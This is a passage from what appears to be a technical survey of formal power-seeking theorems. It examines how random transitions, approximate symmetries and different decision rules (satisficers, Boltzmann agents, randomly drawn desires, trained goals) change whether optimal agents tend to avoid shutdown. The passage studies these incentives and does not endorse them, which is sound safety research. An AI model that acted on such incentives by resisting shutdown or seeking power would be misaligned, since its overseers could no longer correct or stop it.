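and $\phi r$ makes $s$ strictly better. Different reward functions have different partners, so $s$ can't lose the vote in any orbit. Taking expectations over a distribution of reward functions gives the same chain for POWER. The argument also works at a fixed $\gamma$ below 1 if we use visit distributions and leave out the visit to the present state.

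The long-run optimality result needs one more step because an RSD outside the two sets being compared may be optimal. Let $D$ and $D'$ be sets of RSDs available from the same state, and suppose the hull of $D$ contains a relabelled version of $D'$. As in the original theorem, assume that the other non-dominated RSDs share no states with $D$ or $D'$. A weighted average of vectors in $D$ puts weight only on states that $D$ uses. We can therefore restrict the swaps to states used by $D$ or $D'$, which leaves the value of every other non-dominated RSD unchanged. If $D'$ contains an optimal RSD under $r$, then $D$ contains one under $\phi r$, and the counting argument applies as before.

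An agent can produce any weighted average of its options by choosing a policy at random at the start, with suitable probabilities. So the hull of one set of options contains a copy of another set when an agent with the first set could imitate every option in the second, randomising if necessary. The agent would never gain anything by randomising, but the proof only requires that it could.

### Comparing rooms with different slip probabilities

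Suppose two rooms each have two terminal states. In the first room, the agent's slip probability is 0.1, so when it aims at one state, it reaches that state with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. In the second room, the slip probability is 0.2, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Because these probabilities differ, neither room contains an exact copy of the other.

But an agent in the first room can imitate the second. It aims at its target with probability 8/9 and picks a target at random otherwise. The chance of reaching the intended state is then

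$$\tfrac{8}{9} \times 0.95 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

The hull for the first room therefore contains a copy of the second room's options. For most reward distributions, the first room has at least as much POWER at $\gamma = 1$ as the second. If the agent must choose between the rooms, the first is average-optimal at least as often for most reward functions. With uniform rewards, the first room's POWER is 0.650 and the second's is 0.633.

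This containment survives small changes in the probabilities, unlike an exact copy. If a room has $n$ terminal states and slip probability $\varepsilon$, then each state has probability at least $\varepsilon/n$ wherever the agent aims. Conversely, the agent can imitate any probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that are all at least $\varepsilon/n$, by aiming at state $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i - \varepsilon/n}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

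In the two-room example, the smallest probability in the second room is 0.1 and the first room requires only 0.05. The conclusion would still hold if we changed the second room's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.91 and 0.09 for one target, and to 0.87 and 0.13 for the other.

The carpet that raised one room's slip rate from 2% to 3% is therefore less of a problem than it seemed. If a slip leads to a random end state within the room, the uncarpeted room's hull still contains a copy of the carpeted room's hull. Irregular randomness of this kind determines which room the theorems favour, in this case the uncarpeted one.

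More options don't always make up for less reliable control. Suppose one room has three terminal states and a slip probability of 0.2, while another has two terminal states and a slip probability of 0.1. The larger room has more POWER under uniform rewards, 0.70 against 0.65. But an agent there always has some chance of landing in each of the three states, so it can't imitate an agent that only ever lands in two. If one of the five terminal states has a reward of 0 and the rest have a reward of 1, the smaller room is better under three of the five assignments. If one has a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the larger room is better under three of the five, so neither room is better under most assignments in every orbit.

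The hull condition also fails for the comparison with certain shutdown. Shutdown has an entry equal to 1, and if no living option has such an entry, no weighted average of living options has one. We should expect this failure, because the conclusion is false in the orbit with one bad state.

Suppose instead that the switch is unreliable, and pressing it leaves the robot in one of two shutdown states, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the living room has two terminal states and a slip probability of 0.1, its hull contains a copy of this option, so the theorem applies in the living room's favour.

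### How much an approximate copy guarantees

When shutdown is certain, we can still bound how strongly a reward function must favour the smaller set before the swap is sure to reverse its preference. The bound uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. This distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of states. If all rewards are between 0 and 1 and two RSDs are within $\delta$ of each other in total variation distance, their average rewards differ by at most $\delta$.

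Suppose each relabelled RSD in the smaller set is within $\delta$ of some RSD in the larger one, or of a point in its hull. With $M$ for the best value in the larger set and $M'$ for the best value in the smaller, the two inequalities from the exact case each lose $\delta$:

$$M(\phi r) \geq M'(r) - \delta \quad\text{and}\quad M'(\phi r) \leq M(r) + \delta.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

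$$M(\phi r) - M'(\phi r) \;\geq\; M'(r) - M(r) - 2\delta.$$

So if $r$ favours the smaller set by more than $2\delta$, its partner $\phi r$ strictly favours the larger set. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour the larger set as favour the smaller one by more than $2\delta$. The original conclusion can fail only because of reward functions that favour the smaller set by $2\delta$ or less. When the agent has other options too, the swap must leave their values unchanged, and the smaller set must beat them by at least $\delta$ to guarantee that the larger set is optimal after the swap.

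The blue and red doors had probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 against 0.76 and 0.24, so $\delta$ is 0.01. A reward function that favours one door by more than 0.02 therefore has a partner that favours the other. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, swapping states doesn't change the distribution, so the POWER from an approximate copy can fall short by at most $\delta$.

In the slip example with ten living end states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, swapping $\varnothing$ with a living state turns certain shutdown into certain arrival at that state. The agent can reach it with probability at most 0.91, so $\delta$ is 0.09 and the bound is 0.18. When shutdown wins, its margin is 0.01 in the orbit with one bad state and 0.05 in the orbit with six good and five bad end states, both well below the bound.

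For a single swap, the bound of 0.18 is nearly the best possible. If $\varnothing$ has a reward of 1, one living state has a reward of 0.91 and the rest have a reward of 0, then shutdown is better by 0.172, and swapping the two high rewards produces only a tie. Other swaps would make survival better, so the bound on a single swap can overstate how far a whole orbit can go wrong.

Reversals are therefore confined to reward functions that are nearly indifferent, but only relative to the full range of rewards. In the earlier example, the goal has a success worth 1, a disaster worth $-L$, and nine neutral end states including $\varnothing$. If $L$ is 1,000, aiming at the success is worth about −9.09 and shutdown is worth 0, a difference of about nine times the value of success. After we rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, the difference is about 0.009, which counts as nearly indifferent.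 The unscaled difference is the relevant one for a designer who wants to know how hard the agent would work to be switched off.

### Errors that accumulate over time

So far $\delta$ has measured the error in where the agent ends up. Often, though, we know only that the transition probabilities in two parts of an environment are close at each step. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, compares the same policy in two environments with slightly different transition probabilities and converts the errors per step into errors in value.

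If the rewards are the same and lie between 0 and 1, and each step's probabilities differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, the lemma says that the normalised value changes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this is 0.099. At each step, the usual proof adds a loss for the fraction $\delta$ of the policy's probability that goes to the wrong place.

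Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this eventually counts more than all the probability there is. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. Adding this up with the discount gives the smaller bound

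$$B = \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

| Discount rate | Original bound at $\delta = 0.001$ | Bound from overlap at $\delta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.099 | 0.090 |
| $\gamma = 0.999$ | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| $\gamma = 0.9999$ | 9.999 | 0.909 |

No difference in normalised value can exceed 1, so the last figure in the middle column is uninformative. Lobel and Parr prove that their own bound is the best possible. In their worst case, one environment keeps the agent in a state with a reward of 1 forever, while the other moves it to a state with a reward of 0 with probability $\delta$ per step. This risk of moving is the unavoidable hazard from the long-run examples, and $B$ is the share of discounted time lost to it.

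The overlap argument also bounds the total variation distance between the two normalised visit distributions by $B$, so we can replace $\delta$ with $B$ in the margin bound. If two rooms match after relabelling except for an error of 0.001 per step, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ any reward function that favours one room by more than about 0.18 has a partner that favours the other. The bound guarantees nothing once $2B$ reaches 1, which happens when $\delta$ is at least $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. For the guarantee to be useful, the expected number of discrepancies between the rooms within the agent's effective horizon must be roughly less than one.

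A sharper general bound isn't available. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result as a reason to improve how agents learn their models rather than refine the lemma. For the power-seeking theorems, a sharper bound requires extra information about the environment, mainly whether the agent can recover from an error.

Suppose a robot tries to stay at its charging dock. A bump knocks it off with probability 0.02 per step in one room and 0.03 in another, and it always gets back in one step. In the long run it spends 98.0% of its time at the dock in the first room and 97.1% in the second. The difference is about 0.01 however patient the robot is. The worst-case bound for a per-step error of 0.01 is 0.91 at $\gamma = 0.999$, because the bound allows for errors the robot can never undo.

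### Bisimulation metrics and homomorphisms

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed their own tools for near-symmetry, mainly to shrink large MDPs by merging similar states. In the exact version, two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first released in 2004), Ferns, Panangaden and Precup object that this is "not a robust concept", because modellers usually estimate probabilities from data. In their example, two states lead to a third, rewarding state with slightly different probabilities. The two states have almost the same value, but they aren't bisimilar because bisimilarity requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. The blue and red doors failed to match for the same reason.

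Their solution is to measure how far apart two states are. With suitable weights, and with rewards that depend only on the state, the distance satisfies

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[(1-\gamma)\,|R(s)-R(s')| + \gamma\, W_d\big(T(s,a),\,T(s',a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive, so two states are close if their rewards are close and they lead to states that are close. Ferns and colleagues prove that the normalised optimal values of two states differ by at most $d$. But if we merge states within $\varepsilon$ of each other, their simplest bound on the resulting error in normalised value is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which again grows with the agent's horizon.

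Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto introduced MDP homomorphisms, which map one MDP to another while preserving rewards and transition probabilities. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) explains that an optimal policy for the simpler MDP can be lifted to an optimal policy for the original one. The map can also relabel actions, so that "left" in one room corresponds to "right" in its mirror image. This makes a homomorphism closer to a copy than ordinary bisimulation, which compares each action with itself. Exact homomorphisms are as brittle as exact bisimulation, since the probabilities must still match. Approximate homomorphisms allow errors, but their guarantees also weaken as the horizon grows. One bound in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018), measured in total discounted reward, is proportional to the approximation error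 divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$.

These tools take the reward function as given, so we can't apply them directly to the power-seeking theorems. Suppose each door can lead to either of two end states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bisimulation distance between the doors is about 0.01 if the likelier outcome is good behind both, and about 0.5 if it is good behind the blue door and bad behind the red one. To make a claim about orbits, we have to compare one door under $r$ with the other under $\phi r$, which are two different MDPs, and we need a bound that holds for every $r$ at once. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives one method for comparing states in different MDPs, but such methods still start from given rewards. Total variation distance avoids the problem by treating any two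 distinct states as completely different.

Containment also goes in only one direction, whereas a standard metric is symmetric. The larger set must be able to imitate the smaller one, but the smaller need not be able to imitate the larger. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines a one-sided distance as the value of a game in which one player acts from the first state and the other tries to match it from the second, with a penalty for differences in reward along the way. This distance bounds how much more the first state can be worth than the second.

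They designed their metrics partly for undiscounted problems, but the bound for average reward requires the best achievable average to be the same from every state. An environment with a shutdown state and other terminal states doesn't meet this requirement. Without discounting, the distance between two terminal states with different rewards is infinite, because the matching player accumulates the difference in reward at every step forever. The bound does apply when $\gamma$ is below 1.

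We could adapt this game to sets of options by replacing the difference in rewards with a penalty of $1-\gamma$ for each step on which the two players' states don't correspond under $\phi$. The game's discounted value would then be the expected share of time that the imitation fails. This value would bound the loss for every reward function between 0 and 1, so it could replace $\delta$ in the margin bound. For shutdown against ten living end states with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it approaches 0.09 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, matching the direct calculation.

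The adapted game would still fail to capture the hull result. In Zurek and colleagues' definition, the matching player chooses an action and then pairs up the possible outcomes of the two actions. Randomising over actions doesn't help, because each action must match the other player's probabilities separately. For the rooms with slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the game would give a distance of about 0.05 when $\gamma$ is close to 1, although an agent in the first room can imitate the second perfectly with a coin toss. To give the correct distance of zero, a metric would have to let the matching player average over its actions before comparing outcomes.

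## Other formal results that allow for chance

The convex hull argument keeps most of the original setting, in which an optimal agent acts in an MDP and we count permutations of its reward function. Other results change the decision rule, the way goals are drawn, or the environment. We can compare them using an agent that chooses between getting outcome $x$ for certain and tossing a fair coin between outcomes $y$ and $z$. As shown earlier, neither option wins in every orbit for an optimal agent.

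### Decision rules based on expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their decision-maker has a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, and $f(A \mid \theta)$ is the probability that it picks something from a set of options $A$. The rule is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there are $n$ permutations that meet three conditions:

- If a parameter makes $A$ more likely than $B$, each of the $n$ permutations turns it into one that makes $B$ more likely than $A$.
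- The permuted parameters are all allowed.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting parameters.

In every orbit, at least $n$ times as many parameters then favour $B$ as favour $A$. For example, suppose a rule takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks $A$ if it is 1 and $B$ otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five permutations, and the rule picks $B$ for five numbers and $A$ for one. The three-quarters bound on avoiding shutdown is another case, with $n=3$.

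This theorem isn't stated in terms of an environment, so random transitions can't make it false. They can only make its conditions fail or make them harder to check.

Turner and Tadepalli also give a version for lotteries, where a lottery lists the probability of each outcome. It covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. Optimal agents follow such a rule, as do satisficers, which pick at random among the lotteries whose expected utility reaches a threshold, and Boltzmann-rational agents, which pick each lottery with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is its expected utility and $T$ is a constant called the temperature. If $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, and each relabelling leaves the whole menu of lotteries unchanged, then every orbit favours $B$ by at least $n$ to one.

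This theorem does not apply when the probabilities are unequal, just as in MDPs, so it cannot be used to compare $x$ with the coin toss. The condition on the whole menu serves the same purpose as the requirement in Theorem 6.13 that other options share no states with the two sets.

Turner and Tadepalli are more optimistic about chance in their main example, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They argue that most reward functions over the final screen make it optimal to leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. The game is deterministic, but they remark that in a random setting the analysis "would proceed similarly". Whether it would depends on where the randomness is. If a random event affected every screen outside the first room and none inside it, the lotteries available outside would contain no copies of those available inside.

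Without copies, a rule may still be retargetable, and the answer can differ between rules. Take the slip example with ten living end states, a slip probability of 0.1 and one bad end state. An optimal agent favours shutdown by ten to one. Now consider a satisficer with a threshold of 0.9:

- If the bad state is a living one, shutdown is worth 1 and nine of the ten aims are worth 0.99. The satisficer picks among these ten options at random, so it survives with probability 0.9.
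- If $\varnothing$ is the bad state, every aim is worth 1 and the satisficer always survives.

The satisficer therefore favours survival under every permutation. A Boltzmann-rational agent does too, unless its temperature is below about 0.0046. Both rules depend on the number of good options as well as on the best one, and there are more ways to survive than to shut down.

The problem also affects satisficers. Suppose one state has a reward of 0.9 and the rest have 0. If $\varnothing$ has the 0.9, only shutdown reaches the threshold. If an end state where the agent survives has it, aiming for that state has a value of only 0.82, so no option reaches the threshold. One permutation therefore favors shutdown, and none favors survival. The convex hull argument doesn't solve this because it compares only the best option in each set.

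Turner had applied the earlier theorems to preferences over lotteries in a 2021 post, *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*. "VNM" refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy certain consistency axioms ranks them by expected utility. Several utility functions can represent the same preferences. For example, doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged. A result about most utility functions therefore might not hold for most preference orderings. The post concludes that, in the settings the power-seeking theorems cover, most coherent preference orderings also favour power-seeking.

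Assuming that an agent is coherent doesn't extend the power-seeking theorems to new kinds of chance. If one agent assigns utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to three certain outcomes and another assigns 10, 1 and 0, both rank the outcomes in the same order. But the first agent prefers the middle outcome to a coin toss between the best and worst, while the second prefers the coin toss. Both agents are coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine which option an agent will choose.

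### Randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asks what we should expect an agent to do if we know nothing about its desires. The agent assigns a degree of desire to each of finitely many possible worlds. Each act gives each world a probability, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected desire. Gallow calls desires "sampled randomly" if the degrees of desire for different worlds are independent and have continuous distributions that share a mean and are symmetric about it.

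Under these assumptions, any two acts that assign different probabilities to the outcomes are equally likely to be the better one. This is because the difference between their expected desires is a weighted sum of independent symmetric variables, and is symmetric about zero. The certain outcome $x$ is therefore better than the coin toss half the time and worse half the time, and the same holds however much an act leaves to chance.

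The symmetry assumption matters. Suppose instead that each outcome is independently good (worth 1) with probability 0.9 and bad (worth 0) otherwise. Then $x$ is strictly better with probability 0.17, the coin toss is strictly better with probability 0.10, and otherwise they tie. If outcomes are good with probability 0.1, the two figures swap. Gallow's conditions exclude such lopsided desires, which produced the reversals in the slip example.

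With three or more acts, chance begins to matter. Gallow considers "grand world" decisions, in which no world can result from two different acts, for instance because a description of the world includes which act the agent chose. He also makes the stronger assumption that all desires come from the same normal distribution. The expected desire for act $A$ then has a standard deviation proportional to

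$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. This quantity is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a fair coin toss, and smaller still for an act that spreads its probability over more worlds. Gallow proves that if we hold the other acts fixed, the probability that $A$ is best increases with $\lVert P_A \rVert$. An act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst. These effects cancel when there are only two acts.

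For example, if we add a second coin toss between two new outcomes, the certain outcome is best with probability 0.37, and each coin toss with probability 0.32. If each gamble instead picks evenly among ten outcomes of its own, the certain outcome is best with probability 0.43. This probability can never exceed one half, since the certain outcome beats any single gamble only half the time. Gallow also proves that in a grand world decision with $n$ acts, each act is chosen with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$, even without the assumption of normality.

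This bias agrees with the finding that unreliable actions make guaranteed shutdown more attractive. But the slip example isn't a grand world decision, because every aim can lead to every living end state. It becomes one if the agent also cares which state it aimed at, because each aim then has its own ten outcomes. With normally distributed rewards, the probability that shutdown is optimal is as follows.

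| Slip probability | Original slip example | Separate outcomes for each aim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% |

Shutdown becomes more attractive in both versions, but less so with separate outcomes, because ten aims that always miss are still ten different gambles, and the agent can choose the best of them. Gallow observes that protecting the life of a novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance than ending it.

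He also finds a bias towards keeping options open. In his example, the agent is offered a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Almost every plan begins with waiting, so the agent will probably wait if desires are sampled from a normal distribution and every plan leaves the same amount to chance. A "sophisticated" agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards, so it compares the first prize with the best of the rest. With five prizes and identically distributed desires for them, it waits with probability 4/5. In the MDPs of the power-seeking theorems, the two kinds of agent do equally well, because an optimal plan remains optimal at every later step.

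Keeping options open can conflict with leaving less to chance, and even with staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow argues that, other things being equal, a resolute agent is much more likely to play at the first stage than to take the safe option.

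A one-round version shows how this works. Suppose the agent dies with probability 1/6 and otherwise chooses freely among $k$ outcomes, and all utilities, including that of death, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that playing is better than the safe option equals its average value,

$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{1}{2}+\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

This is 0.50 with one outcome, 0.64 with two and 0.84 with ten. Options that the agent gets only if it survives can therefore be a reason to risk death.

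Gallow is sceptical overall. He and Thorstad both distinguish what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue, which also depends on the downsides of trying and the chance of failure. Gallow adds that an act can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely.

### Decision trees and near-absolute power

Tarsney's decision trees are finite and assign utility only to final outcomes. They contain chance nodes, so each position in a tree gives the agent a set of available lotteries. The agent can randomise, so this set includes every weighted average of its members. Tarsney requires three things of the distribution over utility functions: permuting the outcomes doesn't change it, it gives positive probability to every positive-volume region of utility functions, and a utility function drawn from it almost never gives all outcomes the same utility. Unlike Gallow, he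 doesn't assume independence or symmetry about a mean, so lopsided goals remain possible.

He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of positions. Each concerns a choice between two positions and must hold for every distribution that meets his requirements:

- **Weak:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- **Strict:** the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
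- **Absolute:** the agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, ranking the first position higher is strictly convergent. If the smaller set of lotteries is entirely in the interior of the larger one, the ranking is absolutely convergent. The agent may then give something up or take a risk to reach the better position. For instance, if its present position is worth 0.6, a more powerful one is worth 0.9 and failure is worth 0, it should accept up to a 1/3 chance of failure.

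Interior containment still holds after small changes in probability. But a guaranteed outcome is a corner of the set of all lotteries, so it is never in the interior of any set of lotteries. This robust result therefore never applies to a comparison with guaranteed shutdown.

Tarsney's next relation ranks one position at least as high as another if its lotteries include a relabelled version of the other's. This is a published counterpart, for decision trees, of the convex hull condition. His claim that the relation is weakly convergent for any relabelling is too general. Consider two lotteries over three outcomes, with probabilities $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.5, 0.4)$. The second is the first rotated by one place. Three utility functions assign 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others, and the second lottery is better under two of them. A distribution concentrated on these three functions,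 with a little weight spread over all the others, meets Tarsney's requirements and favours the second lottery by nearly two to one. Yet each lottery is a relabelling of the other, so weak convergence would require equal odds.

The claim is correct if relabellings only swap pairs of outcomes, as they do in Turner and colleagues' theorems and the convex hull argument. The claim about Tarsney's fourth relation, which puts the relabelled set in the interior of the larger one, needs the same restriction because its proof relies on the claim about the third.

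None of these relations ranks $x$ against the coin toss, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could be convergent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. From one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get the other nine with equal probability. From another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. If one outcome is bad (worth 0) and the rest are good (worth 1), the first position is worth 1 and the second 11/12. If one is good and the rest are bad, the first is worth 1/9 and the second 1/4. Whichever position we rank higher, some distribution of goals makes the agent more likely to choose the other. Staying off the stairs and reaching the charging dock contrast in the same way, but here both positions involve chance.

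Tarsney expects better predictions if agents have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power is near-certain control over nearly every outcome, so a perfectly reliable off-switch doesn't provide it, because it gives certain control over only one outcome.

Tarsney argues that a position's expected utility and the probability that an agent chooses it both vary continuously with the lotteries available. This is true of expected utility. If the agent can bring about any outcome with probability at least $1-\delta$, and utilities are between 0 and 1, it loses at most $\delta$ compared with absolute power. But the probability of choosing the position can jump, because a tiny chance of missing the intended outcome breaks ties. Suppose the agent chooses between getting outcome $x$ for certain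 and having power over ten outcomes including $x$, and settles ties at random, as Tarsney assumes. Suppose also that a miss leads to a randomly drawn outcome.

| Utilities | Chooses absolute power | Chooses power with a tiny chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform | 95% | about 90% |
| One bad outcome, nine good | 55% | 10% |

In the second row, an agent gains almost nothing by declining power, and a small penalty on $x$ would reverse its choice. Near-absolute power is therefore a good basis for prediction when the agent has much to gain from it, but a poor one when the agent is content with most outcomes.

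### Goals compatible with training

The results so far permute goals freely or draw them without regard to training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the end could have learned to reach either the coin or the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

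In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent is in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down with certainty, while other transitions may be random. Rewards are never negative, and the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. The agent is rewarded for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it collects the reward of $\varnothing$ at every step after shutting down.

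Let $N$ be the expected discounted number of future visits to a living state $s$ under some policy, counting a visit on the next step as 1. Suppose shutdown is strictly optimal and $N$ is greater than 1. Then

$$r_\varnothing > N r_s \geq r_s.$$

After we swap the two rewards, heading for $s$ is worth at least $N r_\varnothing$, while shutdown is worth $r_s$. Since $N r_\varnothing > r_\varnothing > r_s$, shutdown is no longer optimal. If $n$ living states meet the condition, the $n$ swaps give $n$ different goals, so avoiding shutdown is optimal, possibly tied with shutdown, for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the permuted goals.

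The proof needs only an inequality, not matching probabilities, so small irregularities don't invalidate it. Krakovna and Kramar require a policy that reaches $s$ with probability 1 and keeps returning to it, but the inequality holds without that requirement because rewards collected elsewhere can't be negative. In the slip example with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a slip probability of 0.1, $N$ is about 90 for each of the ten living end states. Survival therefore wins by at least ten to one in every orbit without a complete tie. This includes the orbit with one bad state, where shutdown won by ten to one when its reward continued forever. Even if the agent has an unavoidable 1% chance of permanent failure at each step, $N$ is about 50 for a living state it can enter immediately.

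This robustness depends largely on the assumption that rewards are never negative. If every state had a reward of −1, an agent that shut down would receive −1 once, whereas one that stayed alive would receive −1 at every step. Subtracting a constant from every reward never changes the optimal policy when rewards continue forever, but it can when shutdown ends them.

Chance during training could also undermine an argument by Krakovna and Kramar. They argue that permuting the rewards of unvisited states leaves a goal compatible with training, since it doesn't change the rewards the agent received. But suppose an action the agent didn't take in training had a 0.1% chance of leading to unvisited states. If a permutation raised the total value of those states by 100, it would raise the value of that action by about 0.1. This could make the action better than the one the agent took, and the permuted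 goal would no longer be compatible with training. The argument still holds if no action available in training could have led to the states whose rewards we permute.

Krakovna later built on this result with Gunter and Liokumovich in the work on similar environments described earlier. Thorstad's objection to counting permutations still applies here, because Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. *The Veto Variable* describes the result as replacing the idealisation of optimality with one of compatibility with training. If anything, this is generous, since the proof still assumes that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned.

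### The results compared

In the table, the last column concerns small changes in probability that affect some options and not others.

| Result | How chance enters | Assumptions about goals | What it proves | Do small irregular chances break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli, retargetability | Only through the decision rule | Permuted parameters are allowed | Every orbit favours $B$ by at least $n$ to one | Not the theorem, but its conditions may fail |
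| Turner and Tadepalli, lotteries | Options are lotteries | Any utility function, compared with its permutations | Rules based on expected utility favour a set with $n$ copies by at least $n$ to one | Yes, because copies need equal probabilities |
| Gallow | Acts give probabilities to worlds | Independent, symmetric, same mean; identical normal distributions for the bias against chance | Two acts have equal odds; with three or more, leaving less to chance helps | No |
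| Tarsney, same outcomes | Chance nodes in a finite tree | Any distribution that permutations leave unchanged, with two further conditions | A larger set of lotteries is strictly convergent, and absolutely so if the smaller set is in its interior | They can break inclusion, but not interior containment if small enough |
| Tarsney, relabelled outcomes | Chance nodes in a finite tree | As above | Including a relabelled set is weakly convergent, if relabellings only swap pairs | Not always, but they do for a certain outcome |
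| Krakovna and Kramar | Random transitions, but certain shutdown | Compatible with training, never negative, picked at random | At least $n/(n+1)$ of permuted goals favour avoiding shutdown | No, if expected visits stay above one |
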